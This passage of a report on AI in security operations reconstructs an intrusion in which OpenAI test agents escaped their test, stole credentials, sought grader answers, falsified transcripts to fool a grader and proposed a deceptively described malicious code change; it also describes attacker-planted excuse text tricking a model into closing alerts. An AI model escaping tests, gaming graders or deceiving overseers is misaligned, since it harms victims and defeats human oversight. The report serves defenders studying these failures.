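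A company may also have to accept a weaker model. Claude's guardrails blocked the work, so how it would have done on these logs is unknown, but GLM-5.2 often put events in the wrong order in the DiagChain tests. The SANS Institute advises testing an open-weight model before an incident, which can reveal such weaknesses in advance, and warns that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends planning for refusals. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, explains how to set up an open-weight model. Hugging Face's business benefits when companies use open models, but the advice is still sensible.

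### Who should set the limits?

Cisco Talos argues that the organisation defending itself should decide what its model may do. It calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't pay, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. It also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made the commercial models worth the trouble. It describes four ways for a SOC to gain more control:

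| Option | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model in-house | Full control over the model and its limits | Chips, a large initial investment and specialist staff |
| Run a model of one's choice on a cloud provider's machines | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared capacity can bring back the limits |
| Use a commercial model and redirect refused requests to another model | Little initial investment | The two models may interpret the same request differently |
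| Share a model across an industry | Members set the rules and split the cost | Members must agree on the rules, and may all need the model at once |

The third option is probably the most realistic for a company like the furniture maker. It could keep using a commercial model for routine alerts and switch to the fallback only for the few requests that contain attack code.

Cisco Talos recommends that teams start by measuring how often their model refuses. An average over a normal month could be misleading, though. If a model refuses 10 of 10,000 requests, its refusal rate is only 0.1%, but those 10 may be the only requests that came from a real intrusion. A team would learn more by testing the model on the files from an old incident.

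The intrusion is also a strong argument for the providers' limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. A model that can explain attack code to a defender can often help an attacker repair it. Open-weight models weaken the case for limits, but don't remove it as long as the restricted models are more capable. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

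Trusted-access programmes are meant to satisfy both sides by checking who the customer is as well as what the request contains. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and invited other defenders to apply. This would help with the problem Hugging Face had, but only if a company is approved before an attack. Approved customers still send their logs to the provider, so a company that wants to keep stolen credentials in-house needs to run its own model.

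### Rebuilding 17,613 actions

The agents had taken over a machine belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which the company explains that these logs became the main source for the reconstruction.

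The investigators turned the logs into a list of individual actions, such as commands, and matched them with records from Hugging Face's own systems. GLM 5.2 helped decode most of the material that the agents had disguised. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated version of the timeline, gives a total of 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. The total covers more than what happened inside Hugging Face, since most of the 3,779 actions on the first day concerned the escape from OpenAI's test and the outside base.

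Reading 17,613 actions at 30 seconds each would take one person about 147 hours. Grouping reduces the work, since a cluster holds about three actions on average. But if the software puts an unusual action in a cluster of routine ones, a reviewer who reads one example from each cluster may never see it.

According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets (such as passwords and keys), and decoding the material first revealed four times as many. The 25% is presumably a share of the secrets that the investigators eventually found, so both counts would exclude any secret in material they could not decode.

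Hugging Face also used its analysis agents to extract indicators of compromise, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Nobody did the same job by hand for comparison, but the claim is plausible given the number of actions. That time covers the analysis but not the whole investigation, since the full timeline appeared two weeks after the intrusion ended.

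Hugging Face had evidence for its most important conclusions besides the model's reading of the attackers' logs. According to noze, network traffic records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database. The published software packages also still had the expected digests, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, so nobody had altered them. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists too, but noze notes that no independent confirmation of the findings had appeared by late July.

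### How accurate was the reconstruction?

Hugging Face has published no error rate for its reconstruction. The timeline is detailed and much of it agrees with OpenAI's account, but neither the detail nor the agreement is a measure of accuracy. The investigators can't calculate recall, because they recovered 17,613 actions but don't know how many there were in total. Measuring precision would require checking a sample of the actions, or of the cluster labels, against an independent record.

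Wijk and colleagues show how to estimate completeness without a full answer key. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a separate copy of a message board the agents had set up to communicate with each other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Hugging Face could do something similar by picking attacker events from its own system logs and checking how many appear in the reconstruction.

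The published accounts give different impressions of what the agents did if read separately. According to noze, Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI reports that agents modified a private Hugging Face repository and proposed a change to its code, but that the change never went into use and the branch no longer exists. The accounts can both be true if the review covered only what remained in the repositories.

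The logs showed what the agents did more clearly than who they were or what they wanted. Hugging Face's first disclosure wrongly suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found credentials that its agents had taken and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI's name also appeared in the address of a server in Hugging Face's evidence.

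Hugging Face later inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had access to their written reasoning and concluded that the agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Many had an impossible task and already believed that no legitimate answer existed. An agent could open the same files for either purpose, so a list of opened files can't show which one it had.

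An intruder's motive affects what an investigator checks next. If the furniture maker's intruder wanted contracts to sell, the team should look for other customer files, but if the intruder wanted the company's passwords to reach its suppliers, the team should call the suppliers.

### Evidence the attacker wrote

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from software that the attacker controlled, and text that an attacker wrote can mislead a model that reads it. Hugging Face doesn't report how often its analysis agents mistook a decoy for real damage, which wastes investigators' time, or dismissed real damage as a decoy, which is a false negative.

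Records outside the attacker's control help here too. Suppose the furniture maker's intruder had named the stolen archive "autumn catalogue". A model that read only the file name might mistake it for marketing material, but the firewall log would still show 40 gigabytes leaving the file-transfer server. Hugging Face made the same kind of check when it matched the agents' logs with its own records. An action that appears only in the agents' logs is weaker evidence, since the attempt may have failed.

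The OpenAI agents also falsified some of their own records. They believed an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they worked out how to make a transcript differ from what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts. They concern OpenAI's records and don't show that Hugging Face's timeline contains false entries.

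An AI attacker can also leave false statements without trying to deceive anyone. The SANS Institute warns that such an attacker "leaves behind evidence it partly invented". For example, the agents discussed their belief about the grader at length on the message board and organised much of their work around it, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. An investigator who had only the messages would find hundreds of agents describing a system that apparently didn't exist. Their agreement would be weak evidence that it did, because they had got the idea from the same paper and from each other.

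Wijk and colleagues also saw that an analysis model can adopt an attacker's version of events. One agent had proposed a change to Hugging Face's code with an inaccurate description that made it sound harmless. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

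Other errors did not involve deception. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project until they learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for analysis, had deliberately deceived them, since copies of it made up about 5% of the attacking agents. They found no case of it lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed.

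The investigators tried to check their analysis agents' work by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages, and a quoted message often made no sense without its context. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 worth of model time. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators could not have read them all in six days.

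## How analysts decide when an AI gives them a verdict

Security teams usually have a person review the model's verdict before making a final decision, assuming the person will catch the model's mistakes. Microsoft tested this assumption with 167 professional security analysts and its own product, an agent that uses a language model to sort emails employees report as suspicious. Most of these emails are harmless. In a random sample of 93 reported by Microsoft staff, 11 were phishing.

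Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave each analyst 25 of these emails to label as malicious or not. The analysts could look at screenshots, the text of the message, its links and safe copies of any attachments. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts, the control group, got the emails in random order with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged at the front.
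- 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted the queue.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created errors to study by swapping verdicts and explanations. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one phishing email labelled safe and one harmless email labelled malicious. The other 23 emails, four of them phishing, had correct labels. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" labels and 95% of the others were right.

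### What the headline figures measure

Microsoft reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute and were up to 77% more accurate. Bono calculated both figures for a setup in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts read only the rest, which is how the product worked at the time, and assumed that the agent makes no errors. The figures therefore don't describe how the analysts did on their 25 emails.

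Under those conditions, analysts read 11 emails instead of 93, so they would find about 8.5 times as many attacks per email read even if their judgement didn't improve. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

The 77% is the rise in F1. The table also shows a less favorable calculation, in which the agent has 80% precision and recall. Bono writes that these figures are close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large samples.

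| | Control group | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| True positives per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Precision with a perfect agent has to be 1, because the analysts never see a harmless email that they could flag by mistake. Recall is 0.70 because the agent passes on 80% of the attacks and the analysts recognise 88% of those (0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70).

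Bono concludes that the gains "imply no protection costs", because the difference in recall (0.79 versus 0.70) was not statistically significant. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the estimated loss to four percentage points. But the trial was meant to test whether recall stayed within a narrow margin of manual work, such as three points, and the estimate is too uncertain to show that it did. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the favourable reading, though the paper also reports the results that count against the product.

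### When the agent called a phishing email safe

The analysts judged all 25 emails, including those the agent classified as harmless. The next table shows how often they misjudged each kind of email.

| Email | Agent's label | Wrong, with the label | Wrong, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Safe | 14% | 35% |
| Phishing | Safe | 46% | 17% |

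In the trial, the agent's "malicious" label had little measured effect on analysts' decisions. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's alarms, and they certainly didn't accept all of them. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

A "safe" label made analysts much more likely to miss the phishing email. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the label missed the email, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group. The label also prevented many false alarms on harmless emails.

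This result is probably the source of a claim that appeared in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on a Russian security site about AI investigators in SOCs, reports that analysts whom an AI told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without advice. Bono's figures give a ratio of 46/17, or 2.7. That ratio applies only to attacks the agent had called safe. Each analyst had five phishing emails, four of them correctly labelled, so the overall miss rates were nearly equal:

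- with labels: (4 × 12% + 46%) / 5 ≈ 19%
- control group: (4 × 18% + 17%) / 5 ≈ 18%

(Bono's summary puts the control group's recall slightly lower, at 79%, without explaining the difference.)

The labels therefore prevented about as many misses as they caused. Labels from a better agent would reduce misses overall. If r is the share of attacks that the agent catches, analysts who see its labels miss 0.12r + 0.46(1 − r) of all attacks, which falls below the control group's 18% once r exceeds roughly 0.82. If the agent closes the "safe" emails before analysts read them, nobody can catch the attacks it misses, so the total becomes 0.12r + (1 − r) and r has to exceed roughly 0.93. Both thresholds assume that analysts would treat a better agent the same way, which the trial didn't test.

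Trusting the "safe" labels wasn't necessarily a mistake, since 19 of the 20 emails labelled "safe" were harmless. Compared with the control group, analysts who saw the labels raised about four fewer false alarms per queue (0.21 × 19) and missed 0.29 more attacks, which is one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided. The trial gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so the labels improved analysts' scores on these emails. An analyst who closed all 20 unread would have scored even higher. At the furniture maker, though, checking 14 false alarms would take less than five hours, while missing the email that stole Ana's password led to the company losing its designs and contracts.

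Bono argues that because analysts tend to agree with the agent, there is little point in showing them the emails it considers harmless. People in the control group saw the same phishing emails without a label and caught 83% of them, which suggests a different conclusion.

Two features of the trial weaken that comparison. The phishing email labelled safe always came after the five flagged emails, while the control group's emails were in random order, so some analysts may have been tired by then or assumed that the attacks were over. Results from the group that got the sorted queue without labels could have shown whether the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report that group's miss rate for these emails. The errors were also artificial, since the real agent had classified all of these phishing emails correctly. An email that the agent really misclassifies might also fool more people in a control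 group.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias, or following automated advice without enough checking, can produce two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes commission errors, in which somebody adopts wrong advice, from omission errors, in which somebody overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The furniture maker's analyst would make a commission error by blocking the marketing department's storage service because an AI had mistaken the catalogue for stolen data. Never looking at what the backup account read on Thursday night, because nothing had raised an alert, would be an omission error.

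A false "safe" verdict has features of both categories, because the analyst follows wrong advice and misses an attack as a result. Analysts also tend to find out about a false alarm sooner. If the company blocks the storage service by mistake, the printer will phone to ask where the catalogue is, but if it closes the alert for Ana's login, nobody will phone for ten days. Analysts therefore get much more practice at spotting false alarms than false reassurance, which may partly explain why the "safe" labels influenced them more.

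Practitioners seem to worry about the right error, which is missing a real attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from SOCs in 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance got the highest ratings, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks, and most interviewees wanted the models to err towards false alarms. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager expected people to gradually stop reviewing the output as they found that the tool worked. These are opinions and recollections, so they can't show how often people skip reviews.

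### What analysts did with 108 live tickets

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, recorded analysts' decisions during ordinary work at a university SOC. They built an agent that looked up the evidence for an alert and drafted a report with a verdict. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026 and could change anything in the report before filing it. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published ones.

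| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed malicious | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The analysts often had context that the agent lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 came from one rule that detects a kind of network tunnel students commonly set up on their own devices. In one of the seven direct conflicts, the agent had clearly misread the ticket. The alert cited a malware sample as background, and the agent reported it as found on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, including four in which the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

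The analysts downgraded eight of the agent's 30 malicious verdicts and accepted all 38 benign ones. Banstola and colleagues write that these observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, but the downgrades support this only for malicious verdicts. The agent may have been right about every benign ticket, but nobody independently rechecked these tickets, so an attack that both the agent and the analyst missed would look like a correct decision. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have kept the difficult ones for themselves.

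Whether the analysts used the agent depended heavily on how easily they could check its work. In the first four weeks, they tried it on three tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages and search results that the agent had consulted, and later changed the layout of the reports. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

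Analysts can verify every item in a report backed by screenshots and still approve an incomplete investigation. A screenshot, which the model can't invent, can prove that a reputation service listed an address as clean, but it can't show which log the agent failed to search.

Not all analysts want verdicts from a model. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire in which 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 just over 3,000 questions, or about one or two per analyst each week. Most questions were about routine work such as interpreting technical data and editing text, where a wrong answer is less likely to lead an analyst to close a case.

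### A smaller experiment with students

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (September 2025) reported an experiment in which people with a language model did better on routine security tasks but sometimes followed wrong advice on harder ones. The experiment, published in *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), compared 11 master's students who worked without a language model with 10 who could use any model they liked. All had backgrounds in security. The paper doesn't describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

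Both groups did six tasks based on a common professional certificate, two easy, two medium and two hard. The largest reported difference was on a harmless message in the phishing task, which 18% of the unaided students correctly identified, compared with 88% of those with a model. These percentages represent two of 11 unaided students and probably seven of eight with a model, since no whole number out of ten gives 88%. Students with a model also ranked passwords more accurately and agreed with one another more about which security policies worked.

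The evidence of harm on hard tasks is thin. One task asked the students to match four defences with four threats. According to the paper's text, students with a model often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare copies of systems) to long-running intrusions and unknown flaws, but the published chart shows that all of them matched it with ransomware, which the paper treats as a good fit. They also did slightly better than the unaided students at matching automated response with attacks that flood a website (50% against 45%). The clearest problem was on one multiple-choice question, where several of them picked the wrong defence. The paper doesn't compare their answers with what the models had told them, so it can't establish that they followed bad advice.

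Help Net Security also reports that people with low resilience, meaning the ability to recover from stress, gained less from the models and sometimes did worse. The correlation between resilience and performance was 0.92 among students with a model and 0.56 among those without one. But only ten students had a model, and their resilience scores hardly differed. No student worked both with and without a model, so the study can't show that using one made anyone do worse.

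### Why advice helps in one case and misleads in another

These studies are more consistent than they look from their headlines. Advice that is usually right improves the average result, but it still causes new errors where it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. With the AI, their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

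Whether the true percentage is above or below 25% matters for treatment, because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25%. The experts' estimates became more accurate on average with AI, but in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 are the 7% of assessments that the study reports as automation bias.

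A SOC couldn't adopt the 7% as its own rate. The denominator includes every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the risk that a wrong AI verdict sways an expert who was initially right must be higher. Some experts would also have changed their minds without any advice, but no group repeated the task without AI, so their number is unknown.

Whether analysts rely on an AI's verdict probably depends a good deal on how easily they can check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone, and could increase it otherwise. In Microsoft's trial, a typical explanation for a malicious email cited a fake DocuSign notice and a link to the wrong domain, which an analyst can look up. A typical explanation for a harmless email cited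 the lack of phishing evidence found in the investigation, which an analyst can check only by repeating the investigation.

Difficulty matters because people who can't solve a problem alone also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. Experience should therefore help, and the pathologists with more years in the job did rely less on the AI. But experience in security doesn't guarantee practice at the specific task. In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall eight to nine points higher than the others, which Bono attributes to junior staff spending more of their day on reported emails. Thurner and colleagues point out a tension between practitioners who believe that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors and those who think the model helps junior staff most.

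Time pressure is a plausible cause of over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot on their minds. Half of the pathologists' images came with a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger with it, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. Microsoft's analysts earned more for working fast, but they still took about two minutes per email. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but the totals add up only in minutes.) An analyst with a queue of 200 alerts might rely on the agent more than Microsoft's analysts did.

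People can also trust a system too little. In a study of fact-checking described by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, people who saw an AI's scores did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. The share of verdicts that people overturn is therefore a poor measure of whether they overturn the right ones.

Early experience with an AI may affect how much people trust it later. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with an AI's help. They report that people who met an early error stayed sceptical even after the AI improved, while others gradually stopped checking its advice, and that people were more likely to accept firmly worded advice. The paper does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects. They also state that everyone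 saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people could have met an early error.

It may also matter whether analysts read the evidence before they see the AI's verdict. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people working with a chatbot that researchers had loaded with plausible false information. Those who absorbed less of it tended to read the task carefully before starting and to work more independently after checking the chatbot's answer. They may simply have been more careful people, so this doesn't prove that reading first protects anyone. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

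At the furniture maker, an analyst who read the alert for the 02:14 login before the AI's verdict might wonder why Ana was working at that hour. If the same analyst read the verdict first, "user at trade fair in Poznań, login expected", they would probably open Ana's calendar, find the trade fair, and consider the verdict checked.

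## Human checks that can catch these errors

An analyst who checks the AI's verdict against Ana's calendar is only rereading the source the AI used. A phone call to Ana would have settled the question, because she knew she had cancelled the trip. A SOC can't phone an employee about every alert, so it has to decide which of a model's answers need an independent check.

### Five decisions and what they cost

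How much checking an answer needs depends on what the team will do with it.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong answer | Can the team undo it? | What a person should see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or email | Readers act on a false or incomplete account | Yes, until somebody sends it | The draft next to the ticket |
| Searching the logs | Lost time, or a false belief that nothing happened | Yes, while the logs still exist | The query, the log and period it covered, and the number of results |
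| Closing an alert | The intruder carries on | In principle, but nobody has a reason to reopen it | A positive reason to think the activity is harmless, from a source the intruder can't write to |
| Naming a cause or attacker | The team fixes the wrong thing and misinforms customers or regulators | Only partly | The record behind each link, the other explanations and the missing records |
| Isolating a system | Staff lose access and work stops | Usually, but not the lost working time | The signs of an attack, and who depends on the system |

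Drafting and searching are the easiest tasks to hand over to a language model. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, presented at an NDSS workshop in February 2026, describes a six-month field study in one company's SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built language-model tools with the staff. One tool finds computers whose monitoring software has stopped reporting and drafts an email to the owner. A team member must approve the email before it is sent. Other tools help analysts write SIEM queries and find root causes. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. The study didn't measure whether the tools' answers were right, and it leaves the tools' effect on analysts' judgement to future research.

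Closing alerts is much riskier, even with a current model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 4 on a simulated company with 200 employees, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Other software combined weak signals into alerts, which Gemini 4 could then close. It removed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected.

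The results improved when Canale gave the model better alerts and limited what it could close. Under a fixed rule, the most serious alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated two-day periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new periods, it missed four of 23 such attacks.

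Some of this safety came from attacks that triggered more than one alert. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Ana's login produced only one alert, so closing it would leave no other alert open for that login.

A plausible excuse can also fool the model, so the check in the table uses a source the intruder can't write to. In Canale, a simulated attacker could add text to fields that attackers normally control, such as the reason for using emergency access. One text that worked on Gemini 4 described routine maintenance and claimed that the security team had been told on Slack. An analyst can check that claim by asking the security team.

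Naming the wrong cause or attacker can do damage long after the case closes. In an abstract for a Blue Team Con (2026) talk, incident responders warn that such mistakes can leave a back door in the network, and that investigators' findings increasingly feed into legal proceedings and regulators' decisions. The furniture maker can correct its report, but its customers may still remember that it blamed the wrong group.

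### Isolating systems without waiting for a person

Canale also used 73 attacks to simulate what happens when software acts on a model's verdicts. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay that depended on working hours. Under the other, software immediately isolated the account or machine if the model judged the activity malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the verdict was benign, and sent all other alerts to a person.

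| | Human review | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Innocent activity, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency, triggered two of the 16 automatic isolations per day. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the mistaken isolations to 1.3 out of 14 per day.

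The comparison probably overstates how well the human reviewer does, because Canale describes the reviewer only by a delay. If that means the simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, a real one would contain fewer than 32 attacks. But a real reviewer would have to miss nearly half of those 32 before automatic action contained as many. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much faster automation would have been on the same ones.

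Automatic action contained fewer attacks partly because the software also closed alerts. None of Canale's policies isolated suspicious accounts quickly while leaving every closure to a person, but such a policy might keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks.

The share of wrongful isolations would be much higher in a normal company, because the simulated one suffered about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and innocent activity looked suspicious just as often, the software would make 0.14 correct isolations a day and still make two wrong ones, so about 93% would be wrong. Attackers could also trigger isolations on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attack in which the intruder provokes the defensive system into cutting off the company's own staff.

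A 28-minute review can be too slow. SANS states that an attacker can get from the first intrusion to administrator rights over a company's whole Windows network in eight minutes. Even the automatic policy's median time was longer than eight minutes.

A team can deal with this by approving some automatic actions in advance. If software had ended the 02:14 VPN session and blocked Ana's account until she phoned IT, a mistake would have delayed her by a few minutes in the morning. Isolating the main file server could stop work for 600 people, so a person should make that decision. Canale similarly would allow automatic action only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

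### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST has separate guidance on incident response and on AI. It finalised its current incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The guide treats incident response as part of managing cybersecurity risk across the whole organisation.

NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile and invited comments until 30 January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers the use of AI in defence. According to *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm's summary by Farmer and Abutouq, organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves defensive actions that involve AI. A person should also review AI-generated risk content before anyone bases a decision on it. NIST reports that participants at a January workshop on the draft discussed governance problems and ideas for more specific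 guidance, which were to inform the next version.

Naming an owner helps, because otherwise everyone may assume somebody else has checked. But an owner could still satisfy all three recommendations by approving every verdict after a glance, so a team also has to define what the owner must examine.

### A link from each claim to its record

*From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), which presents SANS research on forensic triage, points out that many AI tools only summarise alerts, while an investigation usually needs more than a static summary. In Protocol SIFT, an experimental SANS project, the AI chooses which forensic tools to run and in what order, but only those tools produce evidence. A trained investigator checks and interprets the results.

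*Introducing Protocol SIFT*, by Rob T. Lee of SANS, lists what Protocol SIFT logs at each step: the model version, the prompt that led to the action, the tool, and the tool's raw output. A reviewer can run the same tool again and compare the results. SANS also held Find Evil!, a contest for AI investigators in which every finding had to trace back to a specific artefact or log entry. SANS is adding the top two entries to its free forensic toolkit.

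Some evidence suggests that such links help. Analysts at the university SOC used their AI assistant far more once its reports included screenshots of the evidence, and readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less likely to accept wrong answers when they came with links to sources. Neither result measures how many errors investigators catch by following links. SANS also warns that Protocol SIFT has not yet been validated for forensic soundness.

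Linking a claim to its source record exposes invented records much more reliably than misunderstood ones. "Ana was in Poznań" can link to a real calendar entry that proves only that she once planned a trip, and nearly all the wrong CVEs that GPT-6.1 Sol extracted did appear in the report. The reviewer therefore has to open the record and check whether it concerns the right account, machine and time, and whether it proves the claim.

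### A list of missing data

Links can't reveal what the model never looked at. For that, the reviewer needs a list of the records that could have changed the conclusion but weren't available. For the furniture maker, it might read:

- The file-transfer server's logs from the night of the takeover no longer exist.
- No record shows who read the settings file with the backup password.
- The calendar shows a trip to Poznań, but nobody has confirmed that Ana went.

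Ordinary software can produce part of this list, which is safer than asking a model to name what it overlooked. At the company that Hahn and colleagues studied, the monitoring program on each computer counted as active if it had reported in the past four hours and as stale after that. Some computers had no working monitoring program. If an agent searches for activity on one of these computers and finds nothing, the analyst should see the computer's status next to the result.

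The list also has to show which gaps matter, because analysts would probably learn to ignore a list of fifty equally prominent gaps. When Canale removed the logs of running programs and network traffic from the simulation, one detection method found 28% of attacks instead of 72%. Removing performance data, which made up 14% of all records, had no measurable effect.

Neither study tested whether such a list improves analysts' decisions. The argument for it is that GPT-4.1 closed attack alerts after searches that returned nothing, and that readers of AI explanations noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions.

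### The analyst's judgement first

An analyst can also write down a provisional verdict and one reason for it before the software shows the AI's answer. If the verdict and the answer differ, the alert gets a second review.

Microsoft's phishing trial suggests that having analysts judge an email before they see the AI's label could help, because false "safe" labels led many analysts to miss phishing emails that most of the control group caught. But the trial did not test this order, and some analysts might still switch to the wrong answer after seeing the label. In experiments on other AI-assisted decisions, deciding first reduced over-reliance on the AI, but none of these studies tested its effect on SOC analysts.

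This check uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the analyst has to read the evidence without help. It makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as naming a cause, and for a sample of the alerts the model marks for closing.

### A search for evidence against the favoured account

If the team believes that Ana logged in from Poznań, it should ask what it would expect to find if she hadn't, and then look for that. The login's IP address belongs to a hosting firm rather than a hotel or phone company, which is already a reason for doubt. The team can also phone Ana but shouldn't email her, because the intruder has her password and may be reading her email.

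Time pressure discourages such calls. Hahn and colleagues found that analysts often needed an employee to confirm what had happened and could wait a long time for an answer, especially across time zones. One analyst praised the new query tool for reducing the need to contact users. That helps with routine alerts, but in Ana's case the call would have revealed the error in the calendar. A team could measure the time it saves on calls and still require one when the only evidence of innocence is a calendar entry.

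There is little direct evidence that this check works. The runner-up in SANS's contest is designed to reject its own briefing when the evidence contradicts it, but that doesn't show how much the design helps. AIDA's separate challenger made little difference to the number of missed attacks. Neither example shows how well people do when they look for evidence against their own explanation.

### Can a second model do the reviewing?

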